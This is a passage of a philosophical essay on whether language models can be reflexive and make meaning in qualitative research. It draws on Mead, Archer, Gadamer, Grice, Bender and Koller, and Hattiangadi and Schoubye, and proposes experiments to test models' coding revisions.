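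Some of what researchers call reflexivity depends less on meaning. In 2003, the psychologist Russell Walsh divided reflexivity into personal, interpersonal, methodological and contextual kinds. The methodological kind covers decisions about procedure. For example, a researcher might discover that she used the code "anger" twice as often in the transcripts she read last, and reread them all in a different order. She had to interpret people to assign the code, but she found her own influence by counting. De Paoli's explanation of his temperature setting is also methodological. If such cases count as reflexivity, the premise is true of the golf interview but doubtful for reflexivity in general.

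Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the examination. Hurst advises them to "bracket out" whatever in their own character gets in the way, and to tell readers about the biases that may remain. Braun and Clarke want researchers to work with their subjectivity. An analyst without a standpoint is at a disadvantage only if the aim is to use one, rather than just to remove its effects. The demand for a standpoint therefore comes from Big Q's view of subjectivity, not from the idea of self-examination.

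### Mead on the self

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) asked how anyone comes to have a self to examine. His most famous work, *Mind, Self and Society*, was compiled after his death from students' notes and unpublished manuscripts. Mead noticed that "self" is a reflexive word because it refers to something that can be both subject and object. A body can behave intelligently without a self, and someone running from a pursuer may be too absorbed in escaping to be aware of himself. Mead wanted to explain how an individual gets far enough outside his own experience to become an object in it.

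His explanation, part of which he had already published in *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol* (1922), goes roughly as follows.

1. A gesture is the beginning of an act that another animal responds to. When a hen clucks over food, her chicks come running. In *Mind, Self and Society*, Mead calls such a response the meaning of the gesture, because it is directed at what the gesture leads to, much as a fencer's parry interprets the thrust. Neither animal has to be aware of any meaning.
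2. The cluck does not affect the hen as it affects the chicks, so she indicates nothing to herself. A gesture becomes a "significant symbol" when it arouses in the one who makes it, at least as a tendency, the response that it arouses in others. Speech is good at this because speakers hear themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, a person who shouts "Don't walk!" at someone stepping into traffic may feel herself pull back.
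3. A speaker who responds to her own words as her hearer would is taking the hearer's attitude towards herself.
4. By taking that attitude she becomes an object in her own experience, and this is what having a self consists in. Mead holds that nobody can do it directly, only from the standpoint of other people.
5. Children first take the attitudes of particular people, as when they play at being a doctor. In a team game, a child has to see her own conduct in the light of what all the other players will do. Mead calls this organised attitude the "generalised other", and thinks that it gives the self its unity.
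6. A self therefore requires significant symbols, and so it requires meaning.

Mead's everyday example is someone who starts to say something unpleasant, realises as he says it that it is cruel, and checks himself.

The weakest part of Mead's account is the claim that only language lets someone become an object to themselves. He wrote, "I know of no other form of behavior than the linguistic" that does this, which means only that he couldn't think of a counterexample. Gordon Gallup reported a possible one in 1970. Chimpanzees that were used to mirrors touched marks on their faces that they could see only in the reflection. Mead might have answered that the chimpanzees recognised a body, which he distinguished sharply from a self, but that reply would make his claim harder to test.

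If Mead is right, the premise is true but does little to help the signatories. He describes meaning as a relation between gestures, responses and outcomes, "not a psychical addition to that act", and he attributes the human self to social behaviour rather than to a soul. He thought that only people had significant symbols, but this was an observation about animals.

Mead explains both significant symbols and the self by the ability to take someone else's attitude, which is more awkward for the argument from meaning. A signatory who followed him could not first establish that language models lack this kind of meaning and then infer that they lack reflexivity, because she would need to know whether a model can take another's attitude towards what it writes before she could establish either.

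It is unclear whether language models meet Mead's conditions. A model processes its own words much as it processes the user's, which resembles the way speakers hear themselves. But Mead warns that people can hear without listening, and he requires the speaker's response to their own words to change what they do next. He does not require the kind of self-referring intention on which Paul Grice later based meaning. A model meets Mead's requirement, at least outwardly, when it drafts a blunt reply to a grieving user, writes in its reasoning that the reply would hurt, and softens it. It even tends to respond as the hearer would, in the sense that it can write the hearer's next line. But Mead traced social behaviour to bodily drives that people share, such as those between parents and children, and nobody has shown that a model has anything similar. Whether this matters depends on how much of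 the hearer's response a speaker has to reproduce, and Mead is vague about that.

### Archer on the internal conversation

The English sociologist Margaret Archer (1943–2023) wrote three books on reflexivity. She defined it as the regular use of an ability that all normal people have to think about themselves in relation to their social surroundings, and about those surroundings in relation to themselves. Donati (2024) notes in *What is a person?* that Archer repeated this definition unchanged in all her works. People use this ability in an internal conversation, asking themselves questions and answering them.

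Archer used this conversation to explain why circumstances don't simply dictate what people do. A graduate who gets a job offer far from home faces a situation she did not create, but she weighs it against her concerns, the things she cares about most, and settles on a plan. Archer found that people do this in different ways. "Communicative reflexives" need to talk a decision over with family or friends before they act, whereas "autonomous reflexives" decide alone. "Meta-reflexives" also criticise their own deliberations. "Fractured reflexives" talk to themselves about their problems and end up more distressed and without a plan. Donati objects that one person can use several of these modes, and that Archer understates how much relationships shape the conversation.

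An internal conversation requires two sorts of meaning. It requires linguistic meaning because it takes place largely in words. It also requires concerns, because a person to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. An internal conversation differs from the interpreting that Ceron-Anaya had to do, since the graduate can think about her own future without working out what anything signifies to anyone else.

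Archer called Mead's link between socialisation and inner conversation a "breakthrough", but she had serious doubts about the generalised other. She also held that the sense of self comes from practical dealings with the world and does not depend on language. On this view, a baby who finds that she can move her hand but not the bars of her cot has begun, without using any symbols, to distinguish herself from other things. If Archer is right, the most basic self-awareness does not need meaning in Mead's sense, even if conversations with oneself do.

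Although her definition mentions people, Archer allowed that machines could be reflexive. In a 2021 essay on friendship between humans and robots, she considered the objection that an AI has no "I", and so no self to reflect on and nobody to whom anything could matter. She replied that a robot proficient in language can speak, listen and respond, and that an internal conversation consists of these activities. She called the usual refusal to credit robots with thought "a simplistic definitional denial of their ability to think".

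Archer's example is Ali, an imaginary robot who assists a cancer researcher called Homer. Ali starts by running computations on large datasets about a tumour. When the two realise they also need qualitative data, Ali surveys the software for analysing it, reads evaluations and takes responsibility for extending the project. Later he works out which of his skills he can adapt by rewriting his own programs, and corrects his mistakes as he goes. Archer thinks a robot could become a person through such collaboration, acquiring a sense of "we" before a sense of "I", the reverse of the order she finds in children. *Personhood in the digital realm* (Ábrahám, 2025) contrasts her with Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, who assumed that an agent's body is organic.

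Archer's essay establishes that a leading theorist of reflexivity did not consider being human part of what the word means, but it establishes less about machines. Archer stipulates that her robots are capable of "reflexive error-correction", which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and that Ali wants to help his boss. Speaking and listening are not enough for reflexivity, because otherwise a voice assistant whose microphone picked up its own announcements would be reflexive. Archer's fuller description has the speaker review possible wordings, reject the poor ones and try again. The reasoning that current models write before they answer has this form, although only experiments on self-report can show whether it reveals what produced the answer.

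Concerns are the harder requirement for a machine. Archer argues that caring about something does not take emotion, since people keep spare light bulbs and check warranties without feeling anything. Porpora, in *On robophilia and robophobia*, questions the minor role she gives to emotions, and her examples don't really resolve his objection. They are evidence that a person can act on a concern without feeling anything at that moment, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have concerns.

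### Self-monitoring

A program can check and revise its own output without relying on meaning. Suppose it saves a file as a series of numbers, adds them up, divides the total by 256 and stores the remainder. It then reads back what it saved and repeats the calculation. If the remainders differ, something went wrong, and the program saves the file again. The procedure works equally well on a love letter and on random digits, so it cannot depend on what the file means or whether it matters to anyone. If "reflexivity" covers this procedure, the premise that reflexivity requires meaning is false.

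Other checks depend on content. When a language model rereads its summary of an interview and deletes a sentence that the transcript contradicts, it has to respond to the content of both texts, or do something that reliably gives the same result. This requires linguistic meaning in at least a functional sense, but the model doesn't have to interpret the speaker from a standpoint of its own.

Few qualitative researchers would call either program reflexive, and they don't have to. But they can't use Mead or Archer to support the first premise and then deny that models make meaning in Braun and Clarke's sense. Mead argues that a self requires shared responses to symbols, and Archer argues that deliberation requires concerns. A model might meet one of these conditions without interpreting interviews as a researcher does, or the reverse.

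### Hard cases

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Archer treats this as a mechanical response to the outside world, in contrast with Ali, who responds to changes he has made in himself. Some electronic thermostats also subtract a correction from each reading because their own circuits warm the sensor. Described generously, such a device allows for how its own condition affects what it finds, which is very nearly the definition of reflexivity. But an engineer examined that effect, and the thermostat only applies the resulting formula. If someone hangs the thermostat above a radiator, it has no way to discover that the formula is now wrong. A functional definition should therefore require an analyst to discover an influence as well as correct for it.

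A positionality statement is a passage in which researchers describe their social position and how it may have affected the study. Many journals now require one. Suppose a doctoral student copies the usual sentences from a template and fills in her race, class and gender. Every sentence is meaningful and true, and she is a human being with a standpoint, yet she has examined nothing. Ceron-Anaya's statement is better because he identifies an interview in which his class made a difference and describes what he lost by it. A language model can also produce the template version in seconds. The template version is not evidence that either the model or the student is reflexive.

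People can also examine themselves sincerely and get it wrong. A researcher might believe that she studies debt out of a concern for justice, when in fact she resents a brother who keeps borrowing money. Her research diary is full of self-examination. She has an internal conversation in Archer's sense, and Archer accepts that people sometimes say things they don't mean, even to themselves. Whether she is reflexive as a researcher depends on whether the word describes an activity or a success. If it describes an activity, critics can't exclude a model just because its account of itself is inaccurate. If it describes a success, someone has to check people's accounts of themselves too.

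She might also recognize her motive's effects even if she is wrong about the motive itself. She could notice that she is quick to label borrowers "irresponsible", then go back and correct those labels without thinking of her brother. Noticing and correcting the labels seems to matter more for the quality of the analysis than finding out where the assumption came from.

Finally, suppose a language model codes some interviews, lists the assumptions behind its codes and then recodes. It first labelled the remark about a mother at one end of the scale "parenting reflection". In its list, it writes that it assumed the speaker was reviewing their own choices, when they might have been describing something they never had. It then changes the label on this passage and six others. The model appears to have examined its part in the findings, as Heaton's definition requires. But it may have written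 a plausible list and then a plausible second set of codes, with no connection between them. An experimenter could test this by asking the same model to recode without making a list and seeing whether it changes the same seven passages. She could also replace an assumption on the list with a different one and see whether different passages change.

Being told to look for assumptions should not count heavily against the model, since supervisors tell students to do this all the time. Hurst suggests that a liberal who studies conservative students might team up with a researcher from a conservative household, because other people notice assumptions that we miss. Still, a model that raised a doubt about its codes without being prompted would be better evidence of noticing.

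### What a test could look for

A tester can look for the components of reflexivity separately, without first deciding whether to call anything reflexive.

| Component | What would count as evidence | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an assumption | The analyst names a specific assumption behind its codes that nobody supplied | Functional |
| Tracing its effect | It picks out the passages whose codes depend on the assumption and leaves the others alone | Functional |
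| Revising | It changes those codes when there is good reason to drop the assumption, and keeps them when there is not | Functional |
| A standpoint, as a consistent slant | Its readings lean the same way across datasets, and it can say which way | Functional |
| A standpoint, as having concerns | Disputed, because Archer and Porpora disagree about whether concerns require feeling | Depends on the account of concerns |
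| A standpoint, as a human life and social position | A biography | Constitutive |

Hurst's account of her own research includes both noticing and revising. She came from a low-income family and worked full time while studying at Barnard College in New York. She later realised that the college had helped her career, so she suspected that small liberal arts colleges even out opportunities for poor students, and she wanted to tell that story. Her research on graduates led her to think instead that such colleges may increase inequality, because students who arrive with advantages get more out of them. A reader can follow this revision without knowing anything about her inner life.

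The two sides are most likely to misunderstand each other about one component of reflexivity, having a standpoint of one's own. A model's training very probably gives it a slant, which a tester could measure by comparing the model's codes with those of analysts from several backgrounds. But Jowsey and colleagues ask for a "subjective, positioned" researcher, which seems to mean someone with a place in society and a history there. If that history must be human, the requirement is constitutive.

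Some effects of a researcher's social position can be tested, however. Hurst mentions the strategy of wearing pink to interview older men, because it makes them more likely to be kind to the interviewer. A model that only reads transcripts has no such effect on participants, but neither does a person who reanalyses someone else's interviews, and Heaton's definition comes from her book about that kind of research. An AI interviewer could affect participants, since people may tell a machine more or less than they would tell a person. A tester could compare interviews conducted by a model with interviews conducted by a person, and see whether the model identifies which answers changed because the interviewer was a machine.

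## Meaning-making: interpreting what matters in what people say

The premise that language models cannot make meaning is hard to assess because people in this dispute use "meaning" in at least four senses. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, describe a study that can help tell these senses apart. Valentina Acquaviva, a master's student, surveyed people with pernicious anaemia, an autoimmune disease that limits how much vitamin B12 the body absorbs from food. One participant still felt unwell after thyroid treatment and went back to the GP (family doctor), who said that nothing serious was wrong and that people sometimes have to put up with things.

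Someone who asks what the GP's remark meant might want to know what the words refer to, such as which illnesses count as "serious". She might want to know what the GP intended, perhaps to reassure the patient or to end the appointment. She might be asking what follows from the remark. If nothing serious was wrong, for instance, the patient did not have an untreated autoimmune disease. Or she might want to know what the remark meant to the patient, who seems to have felt dismissed.

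A remark can signify something to a person even if nobody intended anything by it. Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, take an example from Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*, in which a bird keeps answering a grieving man with "Nevermore". They write that the word's meaning changes between stanzas, from never seeing a lost love again to finding no comfort and then to eternal despair. But the dictionary sense of "nevermore" stays the same, and the bird presumably intends nothing, so the change is in the word's significance to the man.

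The open letter's argument depends on this last sense, although the signatories sometimes seem to have a more basic one in mind. De Paoli quotes their statement that generative AI works "without any understanding of the world, or the meaning of the language". If models did not grasp what words refer to, that would be an equally strong objection to using them to sort complaints by topic, which is not what the letter is about. But showing that models do grasp it would not refute the signatories, because a reader can know what every word in the GP's remark refers to and still miss what it was like to hear it.

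### Topics and themes

Braun and Clarke's distinction between topic summaries and themes shows what this kind of interpretation adds. *Towards good practice in thematic analysis*, their editorial for a journal of transgender health, contrasts the topic "good experiences of healthcare" with the theme "validation of my personhood". For example, one patient might say that a receptionist used her new name without being asked, another that a surgeon asked what he hoped for from the operation, and a third that her blood test took only five minutes. All three had good experiences of healthcare, but only the first two remarks fit the theme. The theme might also cover a remark about the name on a wedding invitation, which has nothing to do with healthcare. A shared idea unites the passages in a theme, even when their topics seem unrelated.

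Braun and Clarke test for a topic summary by asking whether the researcher could have written the label beforehand. They also suspect one when a theme closely matches an interview question, or when its name begins with "Experiences of" or "Barriers to", though they allow that a good theme may just have a bad name. Acquaviva asked her participants about their GPs, so she could have written "Experiences with GPs", with positive and negative subthemes, before anybody replied. One theme she developed instead was "GP lottery". Even participants with supportive GPs were anxious, because a good GP might retire or leave the practice. In a topic summary, she would have put these people under "positive experiences" and left out their anxiety.

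The test is less reliable than it looks, because what someone could have written beforehand depends on what she already knows. Another theme in the study was "GPs are dismissive and obstructive". Acquaviva could have guessed this one too, since patients were already complaining that their doctors were unsympathetic. Braun and Clarke print one set of quotations that could illustrate either this theme or the topic "Negative experiences". A language model trained on thousands of published studies could probably suggest "validation of my personhood" without seeing a transcript. A name that sounds interpretive is therefore weak evidence of interpretation, whoever wrote it. Better evidence is which passages the analyst puts under the theme, which ones she leaves out, and how she handles those that fit badly.

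The test does not depend on whether the analyst is human. But in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke also describe themes by their origin, writing that they stem from "the researcher's subjectivity" and do not exist apart from the analysis. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, who favour using AI in this kind of research, also reserve a role for the researcher. According to Glessmer, in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, they would have the model retrieve passages and summarise topics, but nothing would count as a theme until researchers had decided it was meaningful. If this is a rule about what to call a theme, a model could write "GP lottery" and pick out exactly the right passages without having produced a theme.

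### The argument from lived experience

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, Nguyen and Welch (2025) make the most direct case against machines, calling the interpretation of meaning "an inherently human capability" and the essence of qualitative analysis. De Paoli calls it a "category mistake" to reject an analysis on this ground, but that seems wrong, because it makes sense to ask which beings have a capability. The problem with Nguyen and Welch's argument is that a capability can be inherent to humans without being unique to them, as digestion is. To exclude machines, they need a reason why only humans could interpret meaning. De Paoli also quotes their claim that the network design of current models imposes limits that no technical improvement can remove. Even if that is true, it rules out only one kind of machine.

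A more general reason comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which grew out of the study of scripture, law and classical texts. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that scientists explain nature by finding laws, whereas historians understand human life from the inside. People express their lived experience in words, gestures and works, and others understand these expressions by drawing on their own experience. Dilthey believed an event's meaning depends on how it relates to the rest of a person's life, so a failed exam can mean something different twenty years later.

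Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) thought that Dilthey had made understanding too much like re-creating somebody else's state of mind. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that interpreters always begin with "prejudices", meaning expectations given to them by their tradition and upbringing. He did not want interpreters to discard them, because a reader who expected nothing could not notice when a text contradicted her. He also thought that understanding a text involves applying it to one's own situation, as a judge does when working out what a statute requires in a particular case. Big Q researchers hold a similar view when they treat subjectivity as a resource.

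With this background, the argument that only people can make meaning might go as follows.

1. Events signify something to a person because she has a body, a place in society and things she could lose.
2. An interpreter can recognise what an event signifies to someone else only by drawing on a life in which events have signified something to her.
3. A language model has no such life.
4. So a language model cannot recognise what events signify to people.

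The first step seems right. The third is plainly right about bodies and childhoods, but more doubtful on whether anything can matter to a model. The argument depends mostly on the second step, though. *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (2025) relies on a similar step when it argues that attention to context, ambiguity and lived experience requires "presence".

### How much experience an interpreter needs

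Dilthey thought people could interpret experiences they had not lived through. He wrote that he, like most of his contemporaries, had a narrowly limited capacity for religious experience, but that by reading Luther's letters and the records of religious disputes he could relive a struggle far outside anything he had known. The sociologist Max Weber made the same point by citing the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar.

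Historians routinely interpret lives they never shared. In *The Great Cat Massacre* (1984), Robert Darnton asked why the apprentices in a Paris printing shop of the 1730s found it hilarious to put cats on trial and hang them. He didn't see the joke, and took this as a sign that there was something to work out. From a printer's memoir and other material on cats, carnivals and workshops, he concluded that the killing was a way to insult the master and his wife, whose pets ate better than the apprentices did.

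A defender of the second step could reply that Darnton had at least been cold, hungry and resentful. This is fair, but it weakens the requirement from shared experience to some human experience. It also doesn't explain how Darnton got from ordinary resentment to understanding the hanging of cats. Much of that understanding came from documents, which a language model can also have. Historians always have both documents and ordinary experience, so it is hard to determine from their case what the experience adds.

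In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. These participants rated the pain in situations described to them about as highly as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim gave no sign of pain, their ratings were lower and varied more. People seem able to learn a lot about pain from what others say and show, and lacking the experience seems to matter most when nobody expresses anything. The participants had felt fear, grief and much else, so the study is only weak evidence about machines. Still, it gives some reason to expect that an analyst without a human life would interpret what people put into words better than what they leave unsaid.

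Qualitative researchers also differ in how much experience they share with their participants. Acquaviva had no experience of pernicious anaemia or B12 deficiency. Her supervisor, Victoria Clarke, did, and treated herself with injections. Throughout the analysis, they discussed how having or lacking this experience was shaping their readings. Braun and Clarke do not suggest that Acquaviva was unable to interpret the responses, and add that researchers are rarely complete insiders or outsiders. More shared experience isn't always better. A patient whose own GP ignored her for years might hear contempt in a remark that another patient found comforting.

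The signatories could reply that shared experience is a matter of degree and that a language model has none. But Danziger's participants had never felt pain, and they understood a good deal about it. The second step then rests on the claim that an interpreter must have had something at stake at some point. People can recognise that somebody else has something at stake without having it at stake themselves. A bored assistant paid by the hour, for example, can see that a patient is terrified of losing her injections. It is harder to say whether a being to whom nothing had ever mattered could see it too. Examples like these can't answer that question, because everyone in them has cared about something.

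### Judging an interpretation apart from its author

Braun and Clarke deny that a theme can be correct or incorrect, but they think themes can be "stronger or weaker", with more or less interpretative depth, and that the dataset limits what an analyst can claim. A reader can apply these standards to "GP lottery" without knowing Clarke's medical history, by asking whether the quotations support the theme and whether it explains something that "positive experiences" would hide. The historian Roger Chartier criticised Darnton's interpretation in 1985 by asking whether Darnton could treat a printer's written anecdote as a record of what happened, and whether the symbols had been as stable and widely shared as Darnton assumed. Both questions are about the evidence, and they would be just as good if a machine had written the book.

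Readers of an interview study usually see only a few quotations, because the transcripts are confidential. They can't check what the analyst left out, so it helps them to know who she is and what she was inclined to see. Inside Higher Ed gives this as the reason researchers should state their positionality. It is a good reason, and it makes an anonymous interpretation harder to trust, but it applies only when readers lack the data. Anyone who gets permission to use the archived interviews that De Paoli reanalysed can check his model's codes against the transcripts.

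### A missing or borrowed standpoint

Critics of AI can grant all this and reply that even the most distant human interpreter has a standpoint, whereas a model has none or only a borrowed one. They disagree about which of these is the problem. Inside Higher Ed describes ChatGPT as "multitudes absent of a self", which cannot have a single point of view because its training text came from so many people. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, agree that models lack the kind of positionality researchers have, but warn that models may carry the cultural norms of their training data and so favour some people's experiences over others'. Karhu and colleagues object that reflecting on a model's background is very difficult, because researchers would need to know what it was trained on and how this affects its interpretations.

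These objections call for different responses. Researchers would have no slant to disclose if a model really had no point of view, but if it has a slant that nobody has described, they can try to describe it. Salgado and colleagues suggest reading the documentation that developers publish about their models, and treating this as part of the research, just like reflecting on one's own position. They concede that some developers publish very little.

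Anyone who follows Gadamer can't treat a borrowed standpoint as a decisive objection, since he thought that people also get their prejudices from a tradition they did not choose. A better objection is that a model's standpoint may be too easy to change. A model will read a transcript as a GP would, and then as a patient would, if asked. Clarke can imagine the GP's view too, but her years of injections probably influence her reading even when she tries to set them aside. Researchers who use subjectivity as a resource rely on this persistence. The objection would be much weaker if a model's readings leaned the same way whatever role it was given.

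*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) advises against replacing the human analyst in reflexive methods because a model has no dependable social identity and cannot be reflexively accountable "in the human sense". That qualifier makes the claim about accountability true of any machine. The claim about social identity is more informative because it concerns something that participants and readers could notice. A researcher who misrepresents a patient group may have to face its members at the next meeting, and a model doesn't obviously have this reason to be careful.

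### Where a difference would show

Some arguments that machines can't make meaning rest on definitions, so no experiment could refute them. If making meaning is defined as interpreting from within a human life, no model does it. Likewise, no model can produce a theme by itself if a theme has to come from a human researcher's subjectivity, or if something becomes a theme only when a researcher decides that it is one. A reader couldn't use any of these claims to tell a model's interpretation from a person's if the names were removed.

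Other parts do predict a difference. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research*, models leave out odd or ambiguous remarks, or paraphrase them into more normal language, because models generate probable words. This reasoning is doubtful, since a model calculates what is probable given the transcript, and a strange transcript can make strange words probable. But the prediction may still be right. De Paoli's model labelled the remark about a mother at one end of the scale "Parenting Reflection and Experience", which is as flat as the prediction suggests. Perez and colleagues also found that models' summaries captured recurring meanings less accurately than people's did, although the gap narrowed with larger datasets.

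*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* warns of nearly the opposite fault. Models can invent motives and hidden commitments that the data hardly support, which it calls "meaning-mimicking rather than meaning-making". Readers can check this distinction against the transcript, and by this standard a model isn't mimicking if the transcript supports its reading. The same standard applies to people. For example, a sociologist who interprets every complaint about a waiting room as resistance to capitalism is also mimicking.

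The clearest prediction of the argument from lived experience is that models will miss what participants don't spell out. Some of this, such as a long silence after a sensitive question, isn't in the transcript, so a person working from the same transcript would miss it too. A better test would use something that is in the text but left unexplained. An experimenter could take unpublished survey responses, since the model may already have read about the "GP lottery", and look for a patient who praises her GP at length and mentions in passing that he turns sixty-five in March. An analyst who codes this only as a positive experience has missed her worry that he will retire.

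## Whether text from a language model has meaning

Linguistic meaning is what words and sentences refer to and express. The patient's remark that her GP turns sixty-five in March, for example, refers to a man and a month, whether or not an analyst sees why it worries her. Some philosophers deny that a language model's output has even this kind of meaning. If they are right, a model that lists the assumptions behind its codes has not strictly said anything about them.

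A false sentence is a good test case because a string of letters has to mean something before it can be false. Baggio and Murphy use "Peano taught in Bologna" in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician who taught in Turin, so the sentence is false when a person writes it. If a language model writes it, we can ask whether "Peano" refers to Peano, whether the sentence is false, and whether anybody means it. Baggio and Murphy worry about theories on which the string means nothing to the model. The sentence would then be false only because of how readers interpret it, and readers could no longer hold it to the standards of a shared language.

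### Grice on meaning something

In his paper "Meaning" (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice separated two uses of the verb. Spots mean measles, and nobody has to intend anything for that to be so. A lecturer who tells her students that Peano taught in Bologna means something in a different way. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, breaks Grice's analysis of this second kind of meaning into three intentions. The lecturer intends:

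1. that her students come to believe that Peano taught in Bologna;
2. that they recognise that she intends them to believe it;
3. that their recognising this is part of the reason why they believe it.

Grice wanted all three because, on his account, someone can meet some of them without telling anyone anything. In one of his examples, a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene. He wants the detective to form a belief, but hopes the detective won't realise that anybody wanted him to. In another, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and to see that he intends it, but the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

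Grice combined the three into one intention that refers to itself. The speaker intends to produce a belief by getting the hearer to recognise this very intention. A communicative intention succeeds only if the hearer recognises it, whereas most intentions, such as the intention to open a window, can succeed without anyone noticing them.

What a speaker means can differ from what her words mean. Someone testing a new pen might write "Peano taught in Bologna" without trying to tell anyone anything, but the words still seem to form a false English sentence. If language models have no communicative intentions, then they mean nothing by what they write. But to conclude that the writing itself is meaningless, a critic needs a further premise about how words get their meaning on a particular occasion.

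Leighton thinks that critics who require Grice's three intentions for language exclude models "by definitional fiat". A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie doesn't intend her mother to recognize her intentions, yet she is using language. The words "I now pronounce you" depend more on the official's role than on the official's state of mind. These are good reasons not to require all three intentions. But the child does want the cookie, so her case doesn't show that words can have meaning when whoever produces them intends nothing.

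### The octopus

The best-known argument that models cannot learn meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper about natural language understanding. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds and bytes, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

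1. A model that learns only from text receives only form.
2. Meaning relates form to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
3. Form alone does not show a learner what is on the other side of this relation.
4. So a model that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk easily. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it is a great idea, because B used to say such things about A's inventions. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. Bender and Koller expected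 the octopus to fail here, since it could not connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

This argument depends mostly on its definition of "meaning". If meaning is a relation between text and something outside it, a system that learns only from text has access to only one side of that relation, so Bender and Koller write that it has "a priori" no way to learn meaning. A different definition might lead to a different result. The octopus could learn from the messages that coconuts are hard and that people eat them, and some philosophers think that knowing such connections is a large part of knowing what "coconut" means. Even on Bender and Koller's definition, the third step needs defending, because the way people arrange words depends partly on what they are talking about, and a learner might work out some of what they are talking about from the arrangement.

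The claim about how the octopus would respond to the bear is different, because it is a prediction about capability. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. Someone can still argue that these models have not learned meaning in the defined sense, but the definition did not predict what they would be able to write. Many of them also learn from images and sound, so the first step of the argument no longer describes them.

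The argument is also about learning. As Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out, Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether a system that had failed to learn meaning could nevertheless produce meaningful text. (The related question of whether such a system understands anything is the subject of John Searle's Chinese room.)

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

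Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue directly about the text:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of these kinds.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a bat, the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to, even though all her hearers understood it differently. Intentions also seem to determine who "she" is in "Sita saw Maya from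 a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds.

These cases show that an intention can determine which of two or three meanings a sentence has, but they don't show that a sentence without an intention has no meaning, since it might just remain ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend the argument to all words. Marks have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could assign them different meanings. A community's conventions determine which of these languages it uses, but something must also connect a particular use of a word with a particular set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which of the two she is speaking. She can't mean just anything, though, since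 in Toronto, for example, she has no reason to expect her hearers to think of a car.

The intentions they require are modest enough that a child who has never thought about conventions can have them. On their account, Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sports equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the first concept led her to speak.

For the second premise, they argue that nothing inside a model plays this part:

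- The tokens that a model processes often don't match the smallest meaningful units of the language.
- The model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for language at all.
- Training teaches it to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.

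The point about "bat" is mistaken, because the network's layers adjust a word's numbers to the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the adjusted numbers for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. The point about proteins would also apply to people, because a nerve cell responds the same way whether its signals began as light or as sound, yet people can talk about bats. The last point leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. None of this establishes that models have concepts or intentions, but it leaves the second premise with less support than the first.

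### How readers learn from meaningless text

People often learn things from language models, which is a problem for the claim that the models' outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with an example adapted from Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has not said anything, but when Sita finds the trail, she will probably read it as English without trying to, and in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning".

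They think readers do the same with chatbots, and that doing so is often useful. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Strictly, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The reader takes it to refer to the animal because the output is relevant to her question only on that reading, and because that reading is most likely to teach her something.

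This explains how readers choose an interpretation better than it explains why the interpretation they choose so often turns out to be true. Nobody would plan a journey around marks left by ants, but a model's outputs are reliable when people read them as English and unreliable under almost all of the infinitely many other interpretations. English must therefore have a special role in how the outputs came about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the model has learned statistical patterns that correlate with what English speakers mean, and that correlation is not meaning. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that the outputs, unlike the ant's trail, are connected with English through their history, and several of their opponents think that such a connection is enough for meaning.

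### Reference through the history of words

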